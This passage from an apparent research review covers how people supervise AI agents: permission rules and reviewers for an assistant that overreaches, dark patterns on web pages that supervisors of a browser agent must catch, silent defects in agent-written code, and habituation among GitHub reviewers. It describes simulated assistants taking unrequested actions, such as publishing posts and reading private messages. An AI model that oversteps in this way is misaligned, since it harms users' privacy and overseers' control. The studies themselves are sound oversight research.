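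Before the day started, the remaining 35 people chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" as a standing rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approving every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
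| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment for the action and the order of presentation, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the people with the reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from the reviewer group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

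Participants who decided every action let 94.1% of the required actions run but only 40.3% of the overreach, so they could often tell the two apart and did not simply click "Allow" on everything. Completion of required actions was also high in the other two designs.

### The airport call and the public post

Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight: 88% of those asked to approve every action, 84% of those with the reviewer, and all 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt. The call counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but it costs nothing and might be useful.

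Participants were much less willing to approve the public post, which tells strangers that the user is away from home and which the user may not be able to take back. The approval rate was 21% among those asked to approve every action, 30% among those with the reviewer, and 48% among rule-writers who saw the prompt.

One rule covered both actions, because both send information to somebody. It also covered three messages the user needed: a reply to a dinner invitation, a note to a roommate and a meeting invitation for a colleague. Setting the rule to "Never" would have stopped all five, and "Do it automatically" would have let the assistant publish the post. "Ask me first" was therefore sensible for this category, and 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose it.

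The main result holds even if the airport call shouldn't count as overreach. Without the call, the rule-writers blocked about 45% of the remaining overreach, compared with 68% for those asked to approve every action and 60% for those with the reviewer. The published counts imply that two of the other four rule-writers had allowed all sending and two had forbidden it.

### Why the rules settled so little

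Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, and sixteen people chose it for all four categories. For the other 26 rules, participants decided in advance, choosing "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10.

The participants who wrote rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts asking the user to decide, and users approved 133 of them. Nine out of ten overreach actions that ran in this group therefore ran because a user approved them when prompted.

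The rules did little harm. If the rule-writers had approved their prompts at the same 40.3% rate as the people who were asked to approve everything, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than that group did. The rule-writers' much higher approval rate needs explaining.

Part of the difference arose because the most cautious people, who had set "Never" for private information, got no prompt about reading messages. The people who did get one were therefore probably more relaxed about it. But this can't explain the whole difference. The assistant ended up reading the private messages of 19 of the 35 rule-writers (54%), including the two who had allowed it in advance, compared with 12 of the 34 people who approved everything (35%).

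Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions, or a prompt may have seemed less alarming when it was only doing what they had asked for. Yan's data can't test either idea.

### Preference and commitment

Before the simulated day, participants chose from the same three answers to say what they would want in eight examples, two per category. Their choices show how often a preference became a rule.

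In 66 cases a rule-writer gave different answers to the two examples in a category, and 53 of those became "ask" rules, as one would expect. In another 22 cases the rule-writer gave the same definite answer to both examples, either "Do it automatically" or "Never", but only half of these became the matching rule. In the other half, rule-writers left the decision open even though they seemed to have made up their minds.

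They then often went against their earlier answers. People approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that the same person had said "Never" to in the examples, and 17 of the 35 rule-writers approved at least one. These approvals broke no rule, since an "ask" rule permits either answer, and the details of a particular case are a fair reason to change one's mind. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it.

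Definite rules had a drawback too, because the "Never" rules stopped 11 required actions as well as the 31 overreach ones. About a quarter of what they blocked was something the user had asked for. The exception was private information, where both actions were overreach and "Never" would have blocked nothing useful. Yet 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "Never" and 2 allowed access, because they were writing a general rule without knowing which actions would come up that day.

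People may be more willing to make lasting decisions when the questions are narrower. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 US adults whether an imagined assistant could share particular pieces of data with particular tools, such as a travel booking service. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%. In total, they settled 44.5% of requests for the future, compared with 18.6% of the rules in Yan's study. They were also more willing to make lasting decisions when little was at stake, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of finance requests.

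The two studies differ in other ways, so the narrower questions may not explain the whole difference. More commitment is also not always safer. Participants shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated answers. For example, after a user has approved several messages to one recipient, it could offer to allow later messages to that recipient while still asking about new ones. Another proposal is to show people, before they choose "ask", which kinds of action they will be asked about and roughly how often. The experiment did not test either proposal.

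A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to which tool. The study set the categories by hand, but Yan separately tested whether a language model could assign them, using 120 tools that three people had labelled. The model based its choices on each tool's name, description and input format. With a "Never" rule in place, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Because the model judged the tool and not the individual request, it could not have told a private message from a public post if the same tool sent both.

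### Fewer prompts, and the feeling of control

The reviewer group saw 10 prompts, 7 of them overreach, while the group asked to approve everything saw 18. The reviewer group refused 53.9% of the overreach and the other group refused 59.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. If people approve carelessly because they see too many prompts, the reviewer group should have refused a larger share.

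Participants with the reviewer also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, possibly only because the reviewer had already handled most of the easy ones. The extra time did not lead to more refusals.

Yan did not set out to test the effect of the number of prompts, and the experiment can't isolate it because the two groups also had different instructions. Yan told the reviewer group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, which could have made people more suspicious or more trusting of the assistant. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes are also hardly enough to tire anyone, whereas Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more. So the result is not evidence against fatigue in long use, but it does show that showing people fewer prompts is not enough to make them refuse more.

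Writing rules did not reliably save time. The rule-writers spent about 9 seconds on each prompt and roughly half a minute writing the rules, which used up much of the time they gained from fewer prompts. Their total time was 12.9 seconds shorter than for the people approving everything, with an interval from 46.3 seconds shorter to 20.6 seconds longer. The saving would presumably grow over a week of use, because users only need to write the rules once.

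Participants' ratings didn't reflect the difference in protection. They reported high control in all three designs, and none of the five ratings (effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use the design) differed reliably between the rule-writers and the other two groups. A developer whose survey shows that users feel in control has therefore learned little about how much overreach those users stop.

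### How far to trust the result

The later recruitment matters little to the main finding, although it looks like the most serious flaw. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was too small, and these late recruits could have differed from everyone else. But among the 94 people from the initial recruitment whose data Yan kept, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those approving everything and 19.0 points less than those with the reviewer. Including the late recruits made the gap smaller.

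The initial groups were also uneven, with 34, 44 and 16 people. An even three-way draw would produce groups this unequal less than 1% of the time. If the draw was meant to be even, more people may have dropped out of the rules design before finishing, and those who stayed may have been more easy-going. With only 16 people in the rules group, a few unusual participants could also have had a large effect on its results.

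The airport call isn't the only action with a debatable label. Some people would be glad of $12 insurance, and a good travel agent would offer it. A user who says yes has arguably authorised the action, whatever the original request was. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of harm. Another measure, which doesn't depend on Yan's labels, compares what the assistant did with what each participant had wanted beforehand. Yan had predicted that on this measure the rules would match people's preferences more closely than the reviewer did, but the estimate was 3.3 points lower, with an interval that includes zero.

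The whole session took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose money, messages or files, which probably made participants more willing to approve actions. Other features of the study should have made them more careful than usual. More than a third of the assistant's actions were overreach, which would be unusually bad behavior for an assistant. The examples shown before the simulated day also described several of the same actions as things the user "didn't ask for". Many participants still approved overreach after reading this fairly good description of what to look for.

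The analysis of who approved what, and why the rules failed, was exploratory. The comparison of how much overreach was blocked is more reliable, though Yan had not predicted that the rules would protect people less.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In Yan's simulation, the assistant overreached on its own initiative. Web pages can also push an agent or its user into a bad choice, using tricks that designers call dark patterns. Examples include a pre-ticked box to share personal data, an extra item slipped into the shopping cart, and a consent clause buried in a long text.

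Hossain and colleagues cite a September 2025 experiment as evidence on human oversight. It compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. The 22 participants each completed 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, and each site contained one dark pattern. They did eight tasks themselves, and for the other eight they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could pause it, let it continue or abandon the task. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

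Supervising an agent made people less likely to be misled overall. On average across the 16 sites, they avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The researchers report that supervision helped on 14 sites, but their results show an improvement on ten, no change on four where everyone already avoided the dark pattern alone, and a worse result on two. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the figures for single sites are very rough.

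Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. The researchers chose Operator because it was the best of six agents at avoiding these tricks. When they tested it without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On the 11 sites, supervised tasks went well 98% of the time, compared with 90% for people alone. On the five where the agent had stopped to ask, supervisors avoided the trick only 54% of the time, which was still better than the 33% for people alone.

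Those five sites are the best test of the supervisor, and they included the ticked box, a deliberately confusing question and the buried clause. People often avoided such tricks without recognising them, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms without scrolling through them. Abandoning a task had no consequences in the study, whereas a user who wants the subscription would have more reason to carry on.

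Supervising an agent that is weaker than its user could easily work out worse than the user doing the task alone, but studies disagree on how agents compare with people. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns misled 200 people working alone in 31% to 33% of tasks and misled agents in over 70%. But in *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns and the best agent avoided 68.3%. All these agents are at least a year old, so the human figures, which agree fairly well, will probably stay accurate for longer.

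Supervision also had drawbacks. People looked mainly at what the agent had selected, so some never saw the other options on the page. They reported noticing no deceptive design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with what they described in interviews. Eight people missed some of the agent's actions because they kept switching between its written plan and the live page. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had chosen something, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

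Participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms and search through settings, but many wanted to make decisions about money and personal preferences themselves. One didn't want help with shopping "Because it's my money. I'm so cheap." Participants wanted the agent to stop and offer them a choice whenever several options were reasonable, which is similar to what Yan's participants wanted when they chose "Ask me first".

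## Programmers checking agent code that contains a hidden fault

A programmer reviewing an agent's finished code often sees no obvious warning sign, such as a dangerous command or an unexpected payment. The code runs and passes its tests, so she will find a hidden fault only if she thinks of the case that triggers it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often programmers find such faults.

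Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, for example to handle class timetables or members' bills. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before submitting their work, they could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

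Participants resolved 28% of silent defects (10 of 36) in the first round of three tasks and 51% (18 of 35) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions, which one participant said suggested "a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is therefore the better guide to people who have had no warning, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%.

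### Testing the requirement that was broken

In the billing task, the function had to calculate what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well.

Suppose a member has one approved charge of $50. The faulty code gives the right total, so this test doesn't reveal the fault. A more careful programmer might add a cancelled charge of $20. The code still correctly gives $50, because it meets the requirement to ignore cancelled charges. If she instead adds a refund of $50, the total should be zero, but the code still gives $50.

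Billing was the easiest of the six tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
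| Attendance | Left members out of their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

With such a wide range, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

Dissanayake and colleagues also identified where checking failed in the 43 unresolved tasks. In 29 of them, participants never examined a risk specific to the task. They relied on the required checks alone, or did something general such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks they tested a plausible risk that wasn't the problem, and in another five their own test exposed the fault but they didn't realise what the result meant. In the last four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. These counts are approximate because they depend on judgments about what each participant was trying to do,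 and two researchers who independently classified a sample agreed 75% of the time.

Participants did something beyond the required check in about 92% of silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but the quality of their checking improved. The share of tasks in which they produced evidence of the fault rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised it rose from 31% to 54%. A company that logged only whether its programmers did any extra checking would have missed this improvement.

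### Passing tests as a substitute for review

One participant ran the supplied tests and checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used the same shortcut. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described shipping code under a deadline without reading it, once it had worked in a test.

Passing tests are evidence that code works, and participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail. Having the agent write more tests would help, but someone would then have to judge whether those tests are any good.

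In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. They showed 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function listed the numbers that two lists had in common. Its faulty assertion raised an error on some correct results when a number appeared twice in a list, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the fault.

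An assertion that is too weak to catch bad code is more dangerous than one that wrongly rejects good code, because someone may notice a wrong rejection when they run the assertion, but a weak assertion passes without an error. Participants had only a slight sense of which assertions were weak. Their ratings of how completely an assertion described the function had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of bugs it could detect.

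Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. Participants did worse when the explanation left out part of what the assertion checked than when it was exact. Yet they were more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none, which is a reason to be cautious about reading an agent's summary instead of its code.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed over 34 of the 43 unresolved defects. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. A programmer's stated confidence is therefore a very weak sign of whether the code is right.

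Asking programmers how thoroughly they checked is a little more useful. Of the sixteen people who resolved only one of their two silent defects, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, since someone who always claims to be thorough may check no more than anyone else.

Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. The time for successful tasks includes fixing the fault and testing the code again, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other faults. The timetable task took 8.7 minutes on average, and only one person in twelve resolved it.

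The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably distinguished those who resolved the defect from those who did not. Participants who resolved it spent more of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), and may have been reading and thinking during that time.

Programmers with more skill in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Using agents a lot evidently doesn't teach people to check them, perhaps because they get no feedback when they miss a silent defect.

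Kaufman and colleagues, however, found no sign that programming experience improved people's judgments. Their participants assessed a single line of code, while participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could also design and run tests, a task in which skill may matter more. The disagreement could also be due to chance, because so few people were at either end of the scale.

### After a visible failure

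An obvious mistake by the agent might make people check its next piece of work more carefully. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task with a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The first group had only 12 people and the second had six.

The experiment's results don't fit very well with the explanation that a success makes people relax again. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should have fallen back to around 39%, not to 9%. The increase from 39% to 50% is small enough to be chance. The explanation is still plausible, as 31.8% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably.

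The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both the 50% group and the 9% group, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for this.

The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups add up to 13 successes in 35 tasks, but the 40% that the paper reports for the same tasks implies 14. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, its rate would double to 18%, and the difference between the groups, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), would probably no longer be significant. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems fair. A developer shouldn't assume that an occasional visible error keeps users alert.

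### More time on code labelled as AI-written

Programmers look longer at code when they think a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference came from the label rather than the code.

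The label added about 5 seconds to the time people spent looking at a six-line passage, an increase of a third, and 15 seconds to a more complex passage of 25 lines, an increase of 60%. It made no difference to very short passages. It also didn't change the length of the jumps people's eyes made. The researchers use this length to measure thoroughness, since shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but they had mostly looked at it for longer.

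The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, and an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written it. That habit wouldn't help them find a silent defect, because the tests would look fine.

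### Insecure code since 2022

Security flaws are often silent defects, because insecure code can do everything its user asked for. In the best-known experiment on this, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five security-related programming tasks. On four of the tasks, the 33 people who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote secure solutions less often than the 14 who didn't. In a database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that let an attacker run commands by typing them into a text field, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet those with the assistant were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

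One participant asked the assistant for a function to sign messages, added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed them. The code was insecure, but as in the billing task, the tests did not check for the fault.

The experiment was small, and the difference across all tasks combined was not quite statistically significant after adjusting for participants' backgrounds (p = 0.056). Codex is also long obsolete. Later experiments with newer models have not confirmed that assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Working solutions scored an average of 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5 for security, and the differences were not significant. Gemini seemed to help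 developers store passwords safely but hardly helped them avoid some other flaws.

The finding about confidence has held up better, though people seem to be overconfident without AI too. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one task with the assistant GitHub Copilot and another without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, but nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition. They recognised that their solution wasn't fully secure after only 3 of the 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without, a difference that could be chance. On the harder task, Copilot raised the share of developers with working code from 45% to 91%. An assistant can therefore increase the amount of insecure code that looks finished, even if it doesn't make any given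 solution less secure.

Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot in their own words. When the researchers later added a request for security improvements to the saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure or unspecified connection standards. It did not fix the flaws in the login task, so adding such a request is an easy extra check but does not replace knowing what to look for.

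### Experienced engineers and their own code

Experienced engineers would probably do better than Dissanayake and colleagues' participants on code they know well. Someone who maintains a timetable system knows that one class can start at the moment another ends, and may test that case unprompted. They also have to deal with any faults they miss, whereas one participant said they checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes. In Jost and colleagues' study, developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, although those with security experience did not. But even the advanced programmers in the silent-defect experiment left about four in ten faults unresolved, although each task was a single function with a written list of requirements.

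Other features of real work make the task harder. A change to a large project may touch many files, and some of its requirements may be unwritten. People tend to miss rare faults, and a good agent may deliver correct work for days, whereas two thirds of the agent's solutions in the experiment were faulty. As agents and tests improve, the faults that reach a reviewer will increasingly be hard to see, so the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them even as the total number falls. A single session also can't show how reviewers change over months.

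Engineers may be relying on this review more than they used to. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers working with AI assistants, found that they shift their thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. Worry alone is unlikely to make that review effective. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure generated code, but more concerned developers weren't consistently more careful about approving the agent's actions.

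None of these experiments measured how often experienced engineers catch silent defects in their own projects. A company could measure this by planting a few defects in agents' changes before review and removing any that reviewers missed before the software is released, much as Evans and colleagues added extra mammograms to a hospital's ordinary work. It would have to spread the defects over months to keep them as rare as they normally are.

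## Reviewing agents' code in real projects

Agents often submit their code as pull requests, proposed changes that people can review before merging them into a project's main code. Public projects on GitHub keep a record of these reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months. The record doesn't show which changes contained faults, so researchers can't use it to calculate what share of faulty changes reviewers catch.

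### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become less careful as they review more agent code. The study used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and included only projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. It covered the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests in these projects. They wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, so the results concern much weaker agents than today's.

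A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or just comment. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

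The 14.5 points probably overstate how much a typical reviewer changed. It is unclear from the paper whether the tenths divide each person's own history or all reviews together. If they divide all reviews together, the last tenth comes only from the people who reviewed most, who may have been more approving from the start. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews avoids this problem. By that comparison, approvals rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%, or by 6.1 points if every reviewer counts equally. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. This is very unlikely to be due to chance.

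### Habituation or better code?

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the data best. This is plausible because Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but other causes would produce a similar rise in approvals.

Approval may have risen simply because the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the data were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They used a statistical model of each reviewer's history to try to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and found that approval rose with experience but hardly at all with the date. However, each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose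 by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin (9 to 10 points). This suggests that the reviewers changed, but the increases could also be similar if the agents improved at a similar pace.

Teams may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't approving more just because the changes got shorter. But size is a poor measure of difficulty, since a thirty-line change that renames a variable is much easier to review than one that calculates tax.

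Reviewers may instead have learned what to expect. Someone who has seen fifty good pull requests from an agent has a reason to approve the next one more readily. Yu and colleagues argue that such a reviewer would still inspect the code as thoroughly as before, and they treat the fall in comments as evidence of less inspection. But people comment mostly when they have an objection, so more approvals should normally mean fewer comments. Suppose that approving reviews contain no inline comments and all other reviews contain the same number. Non-approving reviews fell from 72.1% of the total to 57.6%, which alone would cut comments per review by 20%, close to the observed 22%. Some approvals do include comments, so the real effect is smaller, but the fall in comments is still weak evidence for habituation over justified trust. Reviewers whose approval rate stayed about the same also wrote about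 as many comments as before.

None of the controls accounts for checks that leave no trace, such as running the code locally or reading it without commenting. The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but pull requests presumably spent most of that time waiting, so it is unknown how long reviewers spent reading.

The best control compares agents' code with human-written code in the same projects, to test whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone. Approvals of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. But better agents and better-chosen tasks would also raise approvals for agents' code alone. If people gave agents the easy jobs and kept the hard ones, that could also explain why approvals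 of human code fell. To find out whether reviewers became careless, researchers would need to count the faults they let through early and late in their experience, which AIDev doesn't record.

### Pull requests without a recorded human review

Many of the agents' pull requests in AIDev have no recorded human reviewer at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in popular projects. They found no recorded review for 20,621 and reviews only by other agents for 7,625, which together make up 84%. Of the 12,975 with any review, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in 31%. (The paper's text gives 40.34% for the last group, which would bring the total to 109%, but its counts give 31.1%.)

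The 84% may include code that someone looked at, because Duma and colleagues had to count a pull request as unreviewed if someone approved it without commenting. The figure also includes unmerged pull requests, and an unreviewed change does no harm if the project never uses it.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Low human review coverage therefore seems to be normal for these projects.

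People comment differently on agents' pull requests than on human ones. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human ones. When these instructions and messages to other automated tools are excluded, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. The remaining comments still include remarks like "thanks". The lower number doesn't prove that people checked agents' code less, because someone may read the code carefully before giving an agent an instruction.

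*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, uses more recent data, from the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. The researchers describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both results can be true, because people may review a larger share of agents' changes and also approve more of those they review. The periods covered by the two studies overlap by only about three months.

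How often people reviewed agents' code depended on the kind of change. Projects merged 69% of agent-written tests without human review, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed is risky if reviewers then take passing tests as proof that the rest of the code works.

When a person did review an agent's merged change, it was usually the person who had submitted it. In the average project, the submitter was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. Somebody else took part in 25.4% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these numbers support opposite conclusions. If the agent counts as the author, the person who gave it the task is an independent reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than human code. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking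 her own work, and independent review has dropped sharply. A safety case that relies on users depends mainly on the submitter, who often has no colleague to catch what she misses.

The amount of code is another problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a change to explain it without AI help, and that work on the change stop if those people can't. The audits would test whether people understand the code, which comment counts don't measure.

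### Why studies disagree about acceptance and effort

Other studies seem to show that people are stricter with agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions of particular lines of code in 300 projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, compared agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared merge rates for files that set up servers and networks.

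| Source | Measure | Agent code | Human code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duma and colleagues | Recorded human participation, same projects | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human review, average project | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* | Merged, use of an agent not disclosed | 87.4% | 78.9% |
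| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* | Merged, use of an agent disclosed | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Zhong, Noei and colleagues | Rounds of discussion with a human reviewer | 11.8% more | Baseline |

The extra rounds of discussion are consistent with the findings of low coverage, because Zhong, Noei and colleagues counted only discussions that a reviewer had started (6,519 on agent code and 116,874 on human code), so pull requests without comments don't affect the result. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or that the first correction didn't work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests but a lower chance for agent pull requests, so the same amount of discussion may mean different things for human and agent code.

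Merge rates depend heavily on which projects use agents. Undisclosed agent pull requests had a merge rate 8.5 points above the human rate overall, but 4.0 points below it within the same project. This can happen if agents submit most of their pull requests to permissive projects. Suppose a permissive project merges 95% of human pull requests and a strict one merges 60%, and each has a merge rate 4 points lower for agents. If people submit equally to both projects and agents submit 90% of their pull requests to the permissive one, the overall merge rate is 77.5% for people and 87.5% for agents.

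Within the same project, the gap was larger, at 10.4 points, when the pull request disclosed the agent. Reviewers may be stricter when they know an agent wrote the code, but disclosed and undisclosed pull requests may also differ in other ways.

People can also often merge their own changes. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 61% of human pull requests that nobody else had approved were merged anyway, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of unapproved agent pull requests. Once someone else had approved a change, the merge rates were almost the same (96% for people and 95% for agents).

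A lower acceptance rate also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch faults. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study that found lower merge rates for Claude Code's pull requests than for human ones by the same authors in the same projects. It also describes a study of rejected agent pull requests in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests, none of which requires a reviewer to find a hidden fault.

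### What reviewers say they look for

Reviewers report holding agents' code to a higher standard than human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, using matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly two thirds (64.9%) initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to verify it, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

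They also gave different reasons for approving code. For human code, the most common reason was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI code, it was that the reviewer could reason through all the critical cases (55.2%), and only 23.8% relied mainly on tests. Reasoning through the cases is the right approach to finding silent defects, although most participants in the laboratory experiment never examined the case that mattered.

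Respondents said they give running the code higher priority, and writing feedback lower priority, when a pull request is written by AI. If they do work this way, comment counts understate how much they check agents' code, because running a program on their own computers leaves no record on GitHub. Some of the decline in comments that Yu and colleagues measured could then come from a change in how people check.

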